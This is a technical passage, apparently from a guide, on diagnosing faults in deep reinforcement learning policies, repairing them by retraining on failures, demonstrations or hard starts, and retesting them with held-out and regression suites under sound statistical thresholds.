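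The taxonomy covers only some of the causes in the table. Three respondents said it was difficult to formulate the problem, including the reward, but Nikanjam and colleagues did not count this as a program fault. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) later examined 2,787 posts and other records and listed 48 fault types, including poorly designed rewards, information missing from the state, too little training and wrong end-of-episode flags. It focused on developers who use established libraries, while Nikanjam and colleagues also covered people writing algorithms from scratch. Neither list has a category for inaccurate simulator physics or impossible requirements, probably because both come from discussions of code.

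Tools can detect some of these faults automatically. DRLinter, by Nikanjam and colleagues, examines the program without running it. It found 75% of the faults in 21 test programs and raised no false alarms, but the team had planted the faults in 15 of them. RLExplorer monitors training for symptoms such as an agent that keeps repeating one action. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool diagnosed 83% of cases from 11 faulty programs. In the paper's study with 15 practitioners, those using RLExplorer found 3.6 times as many faults as those debugging by hand. Both tools are worth running early, though these samples are too small to show how many faults they miss.

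### Faults that leave the learning curve looking normal

A policy can learn even when its training code contains a fault. To test how easily such faults go unnoticed, Gou and Lu ran the environment and the training program as separate processes and altered the data passing between them. They replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, with the previous step's values or with values from another copy of the environment. They also rounded numbers, skipped steps, added false episode endings, and removed or mislabelled real ones.

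Gou and Lu did 900 training runs with faults, using four simulated tasks, one training algorithm and three seeds. Each fault affected one value, 1% of values or every value it could reach, and one task had two further levels. Gou and Lu applied two checks to the learning curves. One required the return to rise by a set amount during training, and the other required the final return to lie within three standard deviations of the average for ten fault-free seeds.

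Both checks missed the fault in 728 of the 900 runs. Even when every value was wrong, the check for a required rise in return caught only 33% to 48% of runs, depending on the task. The final network weights differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed in 888 runs. In the other 12, the fault changed an observation that the training program never used.

The 888 figure does not mean that the faults ruined 888 policies. Training was deterministic on one machine, so changing any number that affected the calculation could alter the rest of the run, much as a new seed would. On Pendulum, a task in which the policy swings up a pole, changing one value shifted the final return by a median of 15 points, while returns from different seeds had a standard deviation of 11. Gou and Lu also tested the final policies in a clean environment. Of the 728 that had passed both curve checks, 723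 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free policies. The tasks were simple and gave frequent rewards, so the same faults might do more damage on other tasks.

The experiment is better evidence against trusting the records. When Gou and Lu replaced every Pendulum reward with zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The curve checks caught this case because the return never rose, but someone looking only at the final logged return would have thought the policy was perfect.

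Gymnasium 1.3, a standard library of environments, had a similar fault. Under one reset setting, its statistics left out the first reward of every episode except the first in each environment. In a test where every episode should have returned 15, it recorded 14 for the later ones. With a pass mark of 15, those episodes would have failed even though nothing was wrong with the policy. Version 1.4 fixed the error.

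Gou and Lu recommend a step ledger, in which the environment and the training program each record what they sent and received, and a program compares the two records step by step. The ledger caught the fault in all 585 runs where they used it, and identified the first wrong step and value. This was almost guaranteed because they defined these faults as differences between the two sides. More usefully, the ledger added a median of only 3% to training time on Pendulum. It can't detect an error inside the environment, such as a gust that the simulator applies twice, because both sides would record the same wrong result.

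### Grouping failures by cause

A search may return hundreds of failures, and diagnosing each one separately would waste time if they share a few causes. Zolfagharian and colleagues used the failures that STARLA found to learn rules for recognising failed episodes. They recorded which of the search's groups of similar states appeared in each episode, and trained a decision tree to separate failed episodes from successful ones. One rule for Cart Pole was:

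not S₅ and S₁₂ and S₂₃

An episode matching this rule never enters group 5 but enters groups 12 and 23. Zolfagharian and colleagues worked out what the rule meant physically by looking up the original states in each group and taking typical values for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right-hand edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. The policy has to push right to save the pole, which sends the cart over the edge. In group 5, the cart is farther from the edge and the pole is more upright, so the policy still has room to recover.

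The Cart Pole rules had a median precision of 98.75%, so almost all the episodes they marked as failures were failures. They also found 98.9% of the failures. But half the episodes in the data were failures. If only 1% of episodes failed and the rules kept the same error rates, fewer than half of the episodes they marked would be failures. The failed episodes also came from STARLA's search and the successful ones from random runs, so the tree may have partly learned to tell search episodes from random ones.

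The rule also describes a moment when the failure was already hard to avoid. The mistake may have come earlier, when the policy let the cart drift towards the edge. *Zetta ζ* (2026), a system for improving robot behaviour, therefore groups failures by the first time at which they depart from successful runs:

t = the first step at which distance(sₜ, sₜʳᵉᶠ) > ε

Here sₜʳᵉᶠ is the corresponding state in successful runs and ε is the difference allowed. Suppose two drones hit the same tree. One leaves the normal path when a gust arrives, and the other leaves it a second later, when it corrects too hard. Their crashes look alike, but this method can put them in separate groups. If ε is too small, harmless variation counts as a departure, and if it is too large, the method detects the problem only near the crash.

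Clustering whole trajectories can also separate different failures. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), the paper on Indago, shows two clusters from a parking task. In one, the car runs out of time before it reaches the right heading, and in the other it hits the car parked next to the space. The two clusters could have different causes, but clustering shows only that the failures within each one involved similar movements. The team should run the diagnostic steps on several failures from each cluster and split any cluster whose failures appear to have different causes.

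For robots already in use, *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses a model that reads images and text to suggest a cause for each recorded failure. A language model then groups the suggestions and flags cases that fit no group. This method can sort more recordings than people could watch, but a recording of a crash doesn't show whether the reward or the training code was at fault. A person also needs to review the flagged cases, since a rare failure may be the only example of a serious fault.

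## Retraining the policy on its failures

If the diagnosis points to training or the reward, the team has to train again. It has five main options, and the easiest to set up are often the least likely to work.

| Option | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | The whole training run | New weaknesses, and no old test result still applies |
| Train longer with the same settings | Computing time | Rare situations stay rare |
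| Oversample failing situations | A simulator that can start episodes where the team wants | Worse behaviour in ordinary episodes |
| Add demonstrations of safe behaviour | A person, planner or search program to produce them | The policy copies the demonstrator's habits where they don't belong |
| Change the reward | Redesign, then usually a long training run | Changed behaviour everywhere, and perhaps a new loophole |

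*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) compares restarting training to rewriting a program from scratch every time a test fails. In its experiments with Super Mario Bros, an ordinary training run took 4 to 54 hours, depending on the level. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can take weeks or months for large systems. Restarting still makes sense when the fault has corrupted what the network learned, for example when a bug taught it that crashes are harmless.

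Training longer does little for rare situations. If a dangerous gust occurs once in 2,000 episodes, a drone will meet it only seven or eight times in 15,000 extra episodes. If a tenth of the episodes start in such a gust, the drone meets it at least 1,500 times. But this also changes what training maximises. With a share p of hard starts, the average return becomes

(1 − p) × return from normal starts + p × return from hard starts.

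Suppose a change in behaviour gains 30 points in the gust and loses 1 point everywhere else. With p = 0.1, the average training score rises by 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 points, so training reinforces the change. In use, where the gust is rare, the average score falls by almost a point. A team may well accept that loss to prevent crashes, but it should do so knowingly.

When the reward causes the failures, the team has to change it, but giving safety more weight may not fix the most failures. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that, in simulated driving, a reinforcement learning policy optimised for safety metrics made 45.5% of the originally unsafe scenarios safe. An edited version of the original policy, which intervened mainly where it predicted danger, made more of them safe.

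### Repairing Mario with successful runs

Policy repair trains an existing policy further to fix specific failures. Tappler and colleagues built a repair method that uses a search program to find safe ways through a level, so nobody has to demonstrate them.

1. *Find one way through.* The program tries sequences of running and jumping, and backs up whenever Mario dies. The places it backed up to are called boundary states. Mario can die from there, but the program has also found a way to survive.
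2. *Breed more successful runs.* A genetic algorithm plays 5,000 episodes of altered action sequences, favouring high returns and unfamiliar states. The program keeps the runs that finish the level.
3. *Test the policy.* Each test replays the actions that lead to a boundary state, then lets the policy take over for a fixed number of steps. One action in a hundred is random. The policy fails if Mario dies.
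4. *Collect examples near the failures.* From the successful runs, the program keeps only the steps close to a state where the policy failed. In Mario, closeness means horizontal distance, and the limit is about as far as Mario travels during one test.
5. *Blend the examples in.* The program fills a memory with 20,000 steps played by the unrepaired policy. Each training update uses 32 steps, at first all from this memory. The share from successful runs rises gradually to half, so that the training data doesn't change abruptly.
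6. *Practise and retest.* The policy plays 5,000 more episodes while still learning from the examples. If it fails any tests, the program repeats the repair with the old and new failures combined.

The updates in steps 5 and 6 include a penalty that makes the policy prefer the demonstrated action. With Q(s, a) again the network's estimate of the return, the penalty is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, demonstrated action),

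where the margin m(a) is zero for the demonstrated action and positive for the others. Suppose the network gives running an estimate of 10 and the demonstrated jump 8, with a margin of 1. The penalty is 11 − 8 = 3, and it reaches zero once the jump's estimate is a full point above running's. Tappler and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.1 in the first repair, to change the policy carefully.

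Tappler and colleagues compared repair with simply training for longer. Both procedures started from a policy trained for 15,000 episodes. One added another 15,000 ordinary episodes. The other added two repairs of 5,000 episodes each, plus the 5,000 episodes used to breed successful runs, so the totals were equal. They repeated each procedure five times per level.

On level 3, which has many pits, the 15,000 extra episodes did not make the policy safer. The first repair removed nearly all the test failures, but the policy still earned a low return because it now failed at a point that none of the 31 tests covered. Tappler and colleagues noticed the new failure from the length of the policy's episodes. For the second repair, they added successful examples near that point, raised the penalty's weight to 1 and lengthened the blending stage. The return then rose and test failures stayed rare.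 So the team needs to watch complete episodes after a repair, even when the targeted tests all pass.

On level 4, where the original policy already earned a high return, the first repair mostly fixed the old failures but caused new ones elsewhere, making the policy less safe overall. The second repair, which trained on both sets of failures, fixed most of them, though one test still failed in three of the five runs. Extra training without repair could also make the policy less safe on this level.

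These results are good evidence that longer training doesn't replace repair, at least in this game. They don't show which part of the repair mattered, because the policies trained for longer never saw successful runs. Showing those policies random parts of those runs would have separated the value of the examples from the value of choosing examples near failures. The second repair on level 3 also used settings chosen after the first repair fell short.

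Tappler and colleagues also repaired a policy that crosses a grid of rooms with lava. They write that the share of failing tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, but the axis of the accompanying chart ends at about 0.03, too low to show 0.16. The share before repair may have been 0.016. If so, repair removed about 61% of the failures, rather than the 96% implied by the text.

### Training on recordings of the failures

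A simpler method is to put the failed episodes straight into the training data. Kang and colleagues did this with the two-legged BipedalWalker robot, using the failures each of their six testing methods had found. They split the episodes into transitions, each of which records the state, action, reward and next state for a single step, and whether the episode ended.

Each repair used 10,000 transitions from failures and 90,000 from the policy's original training data. A failure transition had a sampling weight of 10 and a normal one a weight of 1. The share of failure transitions in the updates was therefore about

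(10,000 × 10)/(10,000 × 10 + 90,000 × 1) = 53%.

Kang and colleagues retrained the policy with 50,000 updates at a very low learning rate, using no new episodes. Failures made up a tenth of the data but more than half of what the policy was trained on. The researchers then ran each testing method on the retrained policy for another 12 hours.

When they used the same method before and after repair, QDFuzz showed the largest improvement, with 41.5% fewer failures. MDPFuzz found 19.5% fewer and random testing 8.1% fewer. CureFuzz found 804 both times. But a repaired policy may have learned only to avoid the failures that one method tends to find, so Kang and colleagues also tested every repaired policy with the other methods. The table shows how the number of failures changed for four of the testing methods:

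| Source of the repair data | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz | SeqDivFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% | +15.3% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% | +23.5% |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% | +22.4% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% | −11.8% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% | +17.6% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% | +17.6% |

Repairing the policy with QDFuzz's failures reduced the number of failures QDFuzz found by 41.5% but increased the number MDPFuzz found by 30.7%. The 41.5% reduction is less impressive than it looks, because repairs with failures from four other methods reduced QDFuzz's count by more. After repair with CureFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 57.7% fewer failures but random testing found 47.8% more, so a team that retested only with QDFuzz would have thought this policy much safer.

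The random-testing column is the best guide to ordinary performance, since random testing doesn't target any particular kind of failure. In that column, three repairs improved the policy and three made it worse. The changes are too large to be explained by variation between tests, because repeated random tests of the original policy varied by only about 1%. They could still partly reflect chance in retraining, since the results don't show how much repeated repairs vary. The changes in SeqDivFuzz's column are less reliable, because it found only 85 failures before repair, so an increase of 15.3% is just 13 more failures.

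Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures improved the policy under all six testing methods. The reductions in failures ranged from 2.0% to 79.5% according to the paper's table, although its text puts the smallest at 17.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute the result to SeqDivFuzz discarding redundant tests. That is plausible as far as starting configurations go, since SeqDivFuzz's were the most varied. But QDFuzz's failures involved more varied movements and were still less useful for retraining, so having many kinds of fall in the data was evidently not enough.

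Kang and colleagues suggest that the failures CureFuzz found were too far from normal conditions, and they advise teams to filter out extreme cases. They didn't test this by filtering the data and repeating the repair. Recordings of failures may also be weak training data because they show what went wrong but not a better action. *FAR* (2026) warns that training on failures alone can be unstable. Its method for helping robots retry failed tasks therefore pairs failed actions with successful ones.

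He and colleagues trained new policies on logs of both successful and failed tests, without running any more episodes. The new policies achieved higher returns than the original ones in an average of 2,518 situations per task. That count includes improvements of any size, and the researchers used the new policies to look for weaknesses in the originals. The result therefore doesn't show that the new policies were fit to replace the originals, but it does suggest that a team should save its passing tests for retraining as well as its failed ones.

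### Starting episodes where the policy does badly

The team can put the policy back in the situation where it failed and let it try other actions, instead of replaying the failure. This requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, but nobody has to know the right action in advance.

Eniser and colleagues started training episodes from states where their reward-based oracle had found bugs. For each task, they prepared 500 or 1,000 pairs of states and tested the policy on them 50 times during training. After each test, they added the states with bugs to a collection of starting states for later episodes. They added a state again each time it turned up in a test, which made it more likely to be chosen.

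The chance of starting from the collection depended on how stable training was. Eniser and colleagues divided recent returns by the largest of them, calculated the average change Δ from one episode to the next, and used

p = α(1 − Δ),

with α usually 0.5. For returns of 80, 100 and 90, the scaled values are 0.8, 1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.15, so the chance of starting from a bug is 0.5 × 0.85 = 42.5%. When returns swing more widely, the policy practises more from normal starts.

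Training on bugs clearly reduced the number of bugs in LunarLander and a simple motorway simulator, reduced it slightly in two grid tasks, and had mixed results in BipedalWalker and a simulated road junction. It also produced slightly fewer policies with high returns. Eniser and colleagues suggest that in hard tasks the policy forgot how to act from normal starts after training on bugs, and kept going back and forth without improving. Where there were few bugs, the policy could overfit to them, so they lowered α to 0.35 in one of the grid tasks. They counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the extra starts, so some of the improvement may come from training on the test cases.

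Hard starts can work very well when most failures come from one place. *BlinkMimic* (2026) describes training a humanoid to copy recorded movements. Most of its late failures came from one recording, in which the person rolls on the floor and then stands up. Correcting the recording's reference positions didn't help, nor did running some training episodes under the conditions expected in deployment. Adding real data from the points of failure to the learned world model didn't help either.

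In three training runs, starting more episodes in the hard parts reduced late failures from 23 to 2, from 22 to 10, and from 10 to 2. The experimenters had decided beforehand to call the change effective if failures fell by at least 40% on average and in at least two of the runs, which makes the result more convincing. They also found that the share of episodes started in a hard part overstates how much practice the policy gets there. The hard part they tracked accounted for 15.6% of starts but only 10.3% of the states the humanoid visited, because most episodes continued past it.

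The team has to decide how long before the failure to start an episode. If the drone is already a metre from the tree at full speed, no action will save it and there is little to learn. If the episode starts ten seconds earlier, most of it may be ordinary flight. *Where It Breaks* (2026), which trains language-model players of Pac-Man, starts episodes from saved states in three ranges between 4 and 32 steps before a death. It tries to do this 80% of the time, but uses a normal start if no suitable state exists, so the actual share can be lower.

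A formal verifier can also supply starting states for training. *VESPA* (2026) draws some of its starting states from counterexample regions, where the verifier has found that a violation is inevitable, and the rest from the normal range.

### Showing the policy how to recover

Exploring from a difficult starting state doesn't help if the policy never happens to succeed. A demonstration provides an example of success, but a person or another system has to produce it.

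In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a person took over a simulated robot arm near the point where its policy started to go wrong. The policy acts on camera images and written instructions. For each failure, the person tried to finish the task from ten slightly different moments, which produced 2,400 accepted recoveries from 240 failures. Controlling the arm took 14 hours and marking when the failures began took 5.4 hours, not counting the rest of the collection work. That is not much work for a simulated arm, but on real equipment the team would also have to recreate each failure.

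Li and colleagues then trained the policy to copy the recoveries, and gave another copy of the policy the same number of updates on its old demonstrations. They restarted both from 240 failures kept out of training. The policy trained on recoveries had a success rate 29.4 percentage points higher. Because both had received the same amount of training, the recoveries must explain most of that difference. Adding the failed episodes, together with a network that estimates how promising each action is, raised the success rate by only another 1.5 points, too little to establish that the failures helped.

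The same training lowered the policy's success rate from ordinary starts by 30.0 points. Mixing in old demonstrations reduced the drop to 16.5 points, but the policy then recovered less well. With a stricter time limit, mixing only reduced the drop from 33.2 points to 30.9. Since most episodes in deployment begin normally, a team could easily improve recovery and end up with a robot that succeeds less often overall.

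*AeroRSI* (2026), a method for improving drones that follow written directions, offers a partial explanation. A policy trained only on repairs also copies their general pattern, such as frequent turns, in the rest of the flight. AeroRSI therefore also trains the policy to keep its current actions where no repair is needed, and replays some repairs from the previous round. It doesn't penalize the original action at a repaired point, because that action may be only slightly worse there and correct in many other situations.

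### Letting a coding agent write the repairs

Software can also provide demonstrations. In *Agentic-Teacher*, Teng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) to repair a policy for simulated robot arms. They ran the policy 50 times on each task. The agent compared failed runs with successful ones, looked for the moment where each failure began, and grouped failures that seemed to need the same correction. If the arm dropped a bowl, for example, the failure might have begun with a poor grasp several seconds earlier.

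For each group, the agent wrote a program to take control at the chosen moment and finish the task. It tried the program on one failure, then on two more, and then on the rest, revising it when an attempt failed. The successful attempts became demonstrations. The final policy ran without the agent's help.

| Set of tasks | Original policy | Trained on its own successes | Trained with agent's repairs |
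|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

Each success rate comes from 50 trials per task. On the two sets of ten tasks, the lead over training on successes is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials, although another training run could change it. On RoboCasa, the original policy had no successes to learn from. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced no successful runs in 400 attempts per task on two RoboCasa tasks, while the agent's programs produced an average of 139. The case for demonstrations is clearest here, because a policy that never succeeds gets no reward to guide it.

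The repairs fixed some kinds of failure better than others. In a task with two coffee pots, the arm's misalignments with a handle fell from 22% of trials to 0%. Collisions on the way to the second pot fell only from 10% to 8%, or from five to four in 50 trials.

A program that solves the task can still be a bad teacher. In a separate test on LIBERO tasks, training on the agent's raw demonstrations gave a success rate of 0%. Teng and colleagues suggest that these movements were too smooth and repetitive, so the policy didn't learn what to do after a small error. They reran the programs while pushing the arm off course with gradually changing noise:

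new push = 0.85 × old push + √(1 − 0.85²) × random push

Each push resembles the last, so the arm drifts to one side for several steps and the program has to bring it back. Demonstrations with this noise raised success to 81%. Removing frames in which almost nothing moved raised it to 89%, and removing the 10 of 120 demonstrations that the original policy predicted especially poorly raised it to 95%.

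Both this policy and the one in the human-takeover experiment first learned from demonstrations and were then retrained by imitation, so the results don't establish how much the same data would help a policy trained mainly by reward. But they suggest that a successful correction may not be good training data.

### Which failures to keep

The team should first drop failures that the current policy no longer shows, that no policy could avoid, or that a simulator error caused. Training on an unavoidable failure could make the policy lose useful behavior for no benefit.

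Of the remaining failures, those in conditions that will occur in use should come first. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, retraining on failures found by random testing repaired the policy better than retraining on those found by QDFuzz, CureFuzz or G-Model. If the policy is so good that random testing finds few failures, the team can search for more and select those that resemble expected conditions. Severe but unlikely failures may also be worth including, with a smaller share of the training.

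When choosing which failures to practise on, the team should treat near-duplicates as a single group. If 900 of the drone's 1,000 recorded crashes involve the same tree and nearly the same wind, sampling all the crashes equally would devote 90% of the retraining to that one crash. The team can instead sample a cause first and then a failure with that cause, giving more weight to causes that are common or dangerous in use. When a cause has only one or two examples, the team can create more by slightly changing the wind or starting position, which reduces the risk that the policy memorises the originals.

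The most useful part of a failed episode is usually the stretch where things have begun to go wrong but a safe action still exists. The team should start training episodes there if the policy sometimes recovers on its own, and add demonstrations if it never does. The drone's episodes could start a second or two before the gust pushes it off course, with plenty of ordinary flights mixed in. The team should also keep some failures of each kind out of training to test whether the repair works on cases the policy hasn't practised.

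## Retesting the retrained policy and deciding when to stop

The team has to test a retrained policy again from the start, including on the tests that the old policy passed, because the earlier results describe only the old policy.

### Three sets of tests

Suppose the delivery drone crashed in 200 recorded flights, nearly all of them in gusts. The team retrained it on 150 and held back the other 50. Rerunning the 150 quickly checks whether the training had any effect. If the drone still crashes in 60 of them, there is little point in testing further. If it passes them all, it may have learned to handle gusts or only memorised those flights. Testing it on the 50 it never practised on helps the team tell which.

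These flights don't show whether the repair broke anything else. For example, the drone may now survive gusts by flying so slowly that its battery runs out on long routes. A regression suite checks for such damage with tests that earlier versions passed and failures that earlier repairs fixed. If the old policy passed a test and the retrained one fails it, the team has found a regression fault.

The results so far don't give a failure rate, because the team chose these tests based on how the old policy did on them. This selection can also make the policy seem to have changed. In a simulator with some randomness, a few old failures will pass on a second run and a few old passes will fail, even without retraining. The team can measure this effect by rerunning the old policy alongside the new one.

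To estimate the retrained policy's failure rate, the team needs to test it on new configurations, drawn as they would occur in use, that were not used in training, repair or choosing between candidates. The zero-failure bound applies only to these held-out tests.

### What six repairs did to 1,000 held-out tests

Kang and colleagues kept 1,000 random configurations for the BipedalWalker robot out of their repairs. The original policy failed 16 of them. They then tested six repaired policies, each retrained on the failures that one testing method had found. They report each policy's new failure rate and its "ratio of regression faults", a term they take from earlier work without defining it. The usual meaning, tests that passed before and failed after as a share of all tests, fits every row. A share of the remaining failures would not, since 2.0% of 26 failures is half a failure. With the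 usual meaning, the number of old failures that each repair fixed follows by subtraction:

| Source of the repair data | Failures after repair | Passed before, failed after | Failed before, passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| G-Model | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures had been the only repair that helped under all six testing methods. Here it fixed 14 failures and caused 14 others, a change not visible in the failure rate, which stayed at 1.6%. Across the six policies, 69% to 88% of the failures left after repair were new.

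Because the old and new policies faced the same configurations, the team can compare them case by case. After the repair with random-testing failures, 970 tests had the same result as before, and these give no reason to prefer either policy. Only the 30 that changed matter. If the repair made no difference on average, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The chance of 20 or more breaks in 30 changes is

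Σ C(30, j)/2³⁰ = 0.049, summed over j = 20 to 30.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.10. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

The same totals can come with much stronger evidence. If the repaired policy had failed the same 16 tests as before and ten new ones, it would also have failed 26 tests, but ten breaks and no fixes give p = 0.002. The team should therefore store the result of every test, not just the number of failures.

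The repair may still have made the policy worse despite a p-value of 0.10, because the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly zero to 2 percentage points worse. A team would need about 2,400 configurations to have an 80% chance of detecting a repair that really breaks 2% of cases and fixes 1%.

The counts need some caution. Kang and colleagues say they report averages over five runs, so a row may not describe a single policy. If it doesn't, the coin-toss calculation only illustrates the method. The researchers also used the 1,000 configurations to check that the original policy was reliable enough to study. If they would have replaced a policy that did badly on that check, the original 1.6% is slightly too low and the repairs look slightly worse than they were.

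The held-out results also conflict with the same researchers' 12-hour searches. After the repair with random-testing failures, random testing found 8.1% fewer failures than before, but held-out failures rose from 16 to 26 in 1,000. After the repair with G-Model's failures, random testing found 27.6% more failures, but held-out failures fell from 16 to 13. One possible reason is that the searches count failures in a fixed time, and a repair can change how many tests fit into 12 hours. The held-out set has a known number of tests, but it is small. Neither set of results is reliable enough to rank the six repairs.

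### The cost of trying again

A team whose policy fails the retest will usually retrain and test again. This makes it more likely that a bad policy will pass, even if each test is sound on its own. If every candidate is unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%, as with picking the best of ten seeds. With twenty candidates, it is 64%.

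Reusing the same tests makes the problem worse, because developers can adapt to them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated this for medical prediction models, which raise the same statistical problem as policies. The simulation started from the best possible model, so any change made it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, each tested on the same 100 cases with a 10% allowance for error. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and when one did, pushed further in the same direction.

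At least one harmful change passed the tests in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC (the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a patient with the condition than to one without it) had improved by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

Fresh tests for each candidate stop developers from adapting to the tests, and in a simulator they take only computing time. But each attempt is still another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck, so the 40% figure applies even with fresh tests. The team therefore also needs a stricter threshold. If it limits itself to ten attempts, it can allow each a 0.5% chance of a wrong pass instead of 5%, which keeps the total chance below 5%. To claim that fewer than 0.1% of flights fail, it then needs 5,296 flights without a failure, up from 2,995.

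A team that doesn't want to limit the number of attempts can allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the first candidate, half that for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first candidate then needs about 3,700 clean flights and the tenth about 9,900. The longer test seems fair, since a candidate that follows nine failures deserves more suspicion.

Some tests, such as runs on a real robot, are too expensive to replace. Feng and colleagues show that a team can reuse them if developers learn only whether each candidate passed or failed, and if the threshold accounts for every candidate that those results could have led to. Developers may propose a different update after a pass than after a fail, so 15 updates allow 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible candidates. Splitting the allowed error equally among them makes each test very strict. In one simulation where most updates were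 improvements, the standard equal split approved only 2 on average, while the best method approved 5.5. That method transfers the error allowance of each approved update to later ones, and it requires developers to describe in advance how they plan to update the model.

The calculation is simpler for a team that stops at the first pass. Every earlier result was a failure, so only one sequence of results could have influenced retraining, and the team can divide the allowed error by the number of attempts. This works only if developers don't look at which tests failed. They will usually want to, because diagnosis starts with the failed episode. Once they have looked, those tests belong in the regression suite, and the team needs new ones to estimate the failure rate.

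Updates can also make a policy gradually worse if each one only has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They accept an update if it improves at least one measure and worsens the others by no more than a small margin. Suppose the drone's margin is 0.5 percentage points. One update raises collisions by 0.5 points and lowers late deliveries by 0.1. The next lowers collisions by 0.1 and raises late deliveries by 0.5. Both updates meet the rule, but both rates are now 0.4 points higher than at the start.

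Such drift was common in their simulations when the approval rule did not control errors over the whole series of updates. Comparing each update with the original version limits the total loss, but a later update can then lose all the improvement made since the original. The team can require both comparisons.

### Keeping the tests few enough to rerun

A regression suite grows with every repair, and eventually it becomes too large to run in full on every candidate. Sony faced a similar problem before it released Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing policy, to players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, when it had to choose one of hundreds of good policies. Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) describes a method for choosing a few test races whose scores stay close to those from the full set.

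The method starts from a table in which A(i, j) is the result of policy j on test i. With w the weights of the full set, it looks for a few tests and new weights v that keep this error small for every policy:

error(j) = |Σ vᵢ A(i, j) − Σ wᵢ A(i, j)|

Sony AI gives an example with five policies and five opponents. If there is time for only one test, the hardest opponent is a poor choice because only the best policy does well against it. Policy 3 scores −1 against that opponent but averages 0.4 over all five tests, so the error is 1.4. Testing against an opponent that separates the stronger policies from the weaker ones gives an error of at most 0.6 for any policy.

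RPOSST treats test selection as a game in which one player picks the tests and their weights, and an adversary then picks the policies and the weights for the full set of tests that produce the largest errors. This prepares the suite for policies that don't exist yet and for designers who later change their minds about which tests matter most.

*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) tested RPOSST on 46 Gran Turismo drivers, 43 of them trained policies. Each driver also served as a test opponent for the others. In 100 repeats, each withholding the results of a fifth of the drivers, RPOSST chose the same two opponents 90% of the time. One won about half its races. The other was weaker, which helped to identify both the worst and the best drivers. Races against these two identified the same three strongest drivers as races against all 46.

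At 20 races per opponent, testing a new policy takes 40 races instead of 920. Racing all 46 drivers against each other takes about 20,700 races, so the races saved exceed that number after about 24 new policies.

The two opponents are good for choosing between candidates, but not for deciding whether the chosen one is safe. A policy that had no collisions in 40 races could still collide in 7% of races. When Morrill and colleagues changed the scoring to penalise collisions, RPOSST and the simpler methods all made larger errors. The guarantee also assumes that future policies behave like mixtures of the policies in the table, so a new kind of crash introduced by a repair could go unnoticed.

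*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* instead targets common weaknesses, using solvable tests that most strong policies fail. Choosing tests only by the share of policies that fail them could fill the suite with near-duplicates, so the method sorts the tests into a grid, as MAP-Elites does, and keeps the hardest test in each cell. The grid groups tests by how differently the policies play from the starting point and how confident they are.

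The paper compared suites selected by 15 policies with suites selected by one, and ran both on 20 other policies in four small Atari-style games. The tests selected by 15 policies were harder in every game, by about 5 to 17 percentage points when MDPFuzz supplied the candidates. However, adding more policies soon brings little benefit. With m policies, the highest possible share of failures is (m − 1)/m, so a third policy raises the maximum from 50% to 67%, while a sixteenth raises it from 93.3% to 93.8%. Computing time grows in proportion to m.

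In Space Invaders, sorting the tests into cells raised the number of different observations per test from 2.3, for the 2,500 hardest tests, to 30.9. In Breakout, sorting reduced the variety slightly, from 14.4 to 12.2, so the team should check that the cells suit its own task.

### Release, restrict, monitor or give up

Retraining is only one possible response to a failed retest, and after several rounds it may be a poor one.

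| Result of the retest | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Held-out tests meet the pass mark, with no serious regression faults | Release for the conditions tested |
| The repair fixed the old failures, and the new ones share an identifiable cause | Retrain, if the plan allows another attempt |
| Fixes and breaks have cancelled out for several rounds | Change the reward, sensors or network before training again |
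| Failures occur only in conditions that the machine can detect in advance | Restrict the conditions of use |
| Failures give warning, and a fallback can still act | Add a runtime monitor or shield |
| The attempts or the budget have run out | Abandon the policy |

For example, the drone team could release its policy only for winds up to 4.5 metres per second. If the team chose that limit after seeing where the crashes occurred, it needs fresh tests below the limit. A limit chosen this way tends to exclude some crashes that happened by chance as well as those caused by stronger wind, which makes the remaining flights look safer than they are. The drone also has to measure the wind and have a safe way to land if the wind rises above the limit during a flight.

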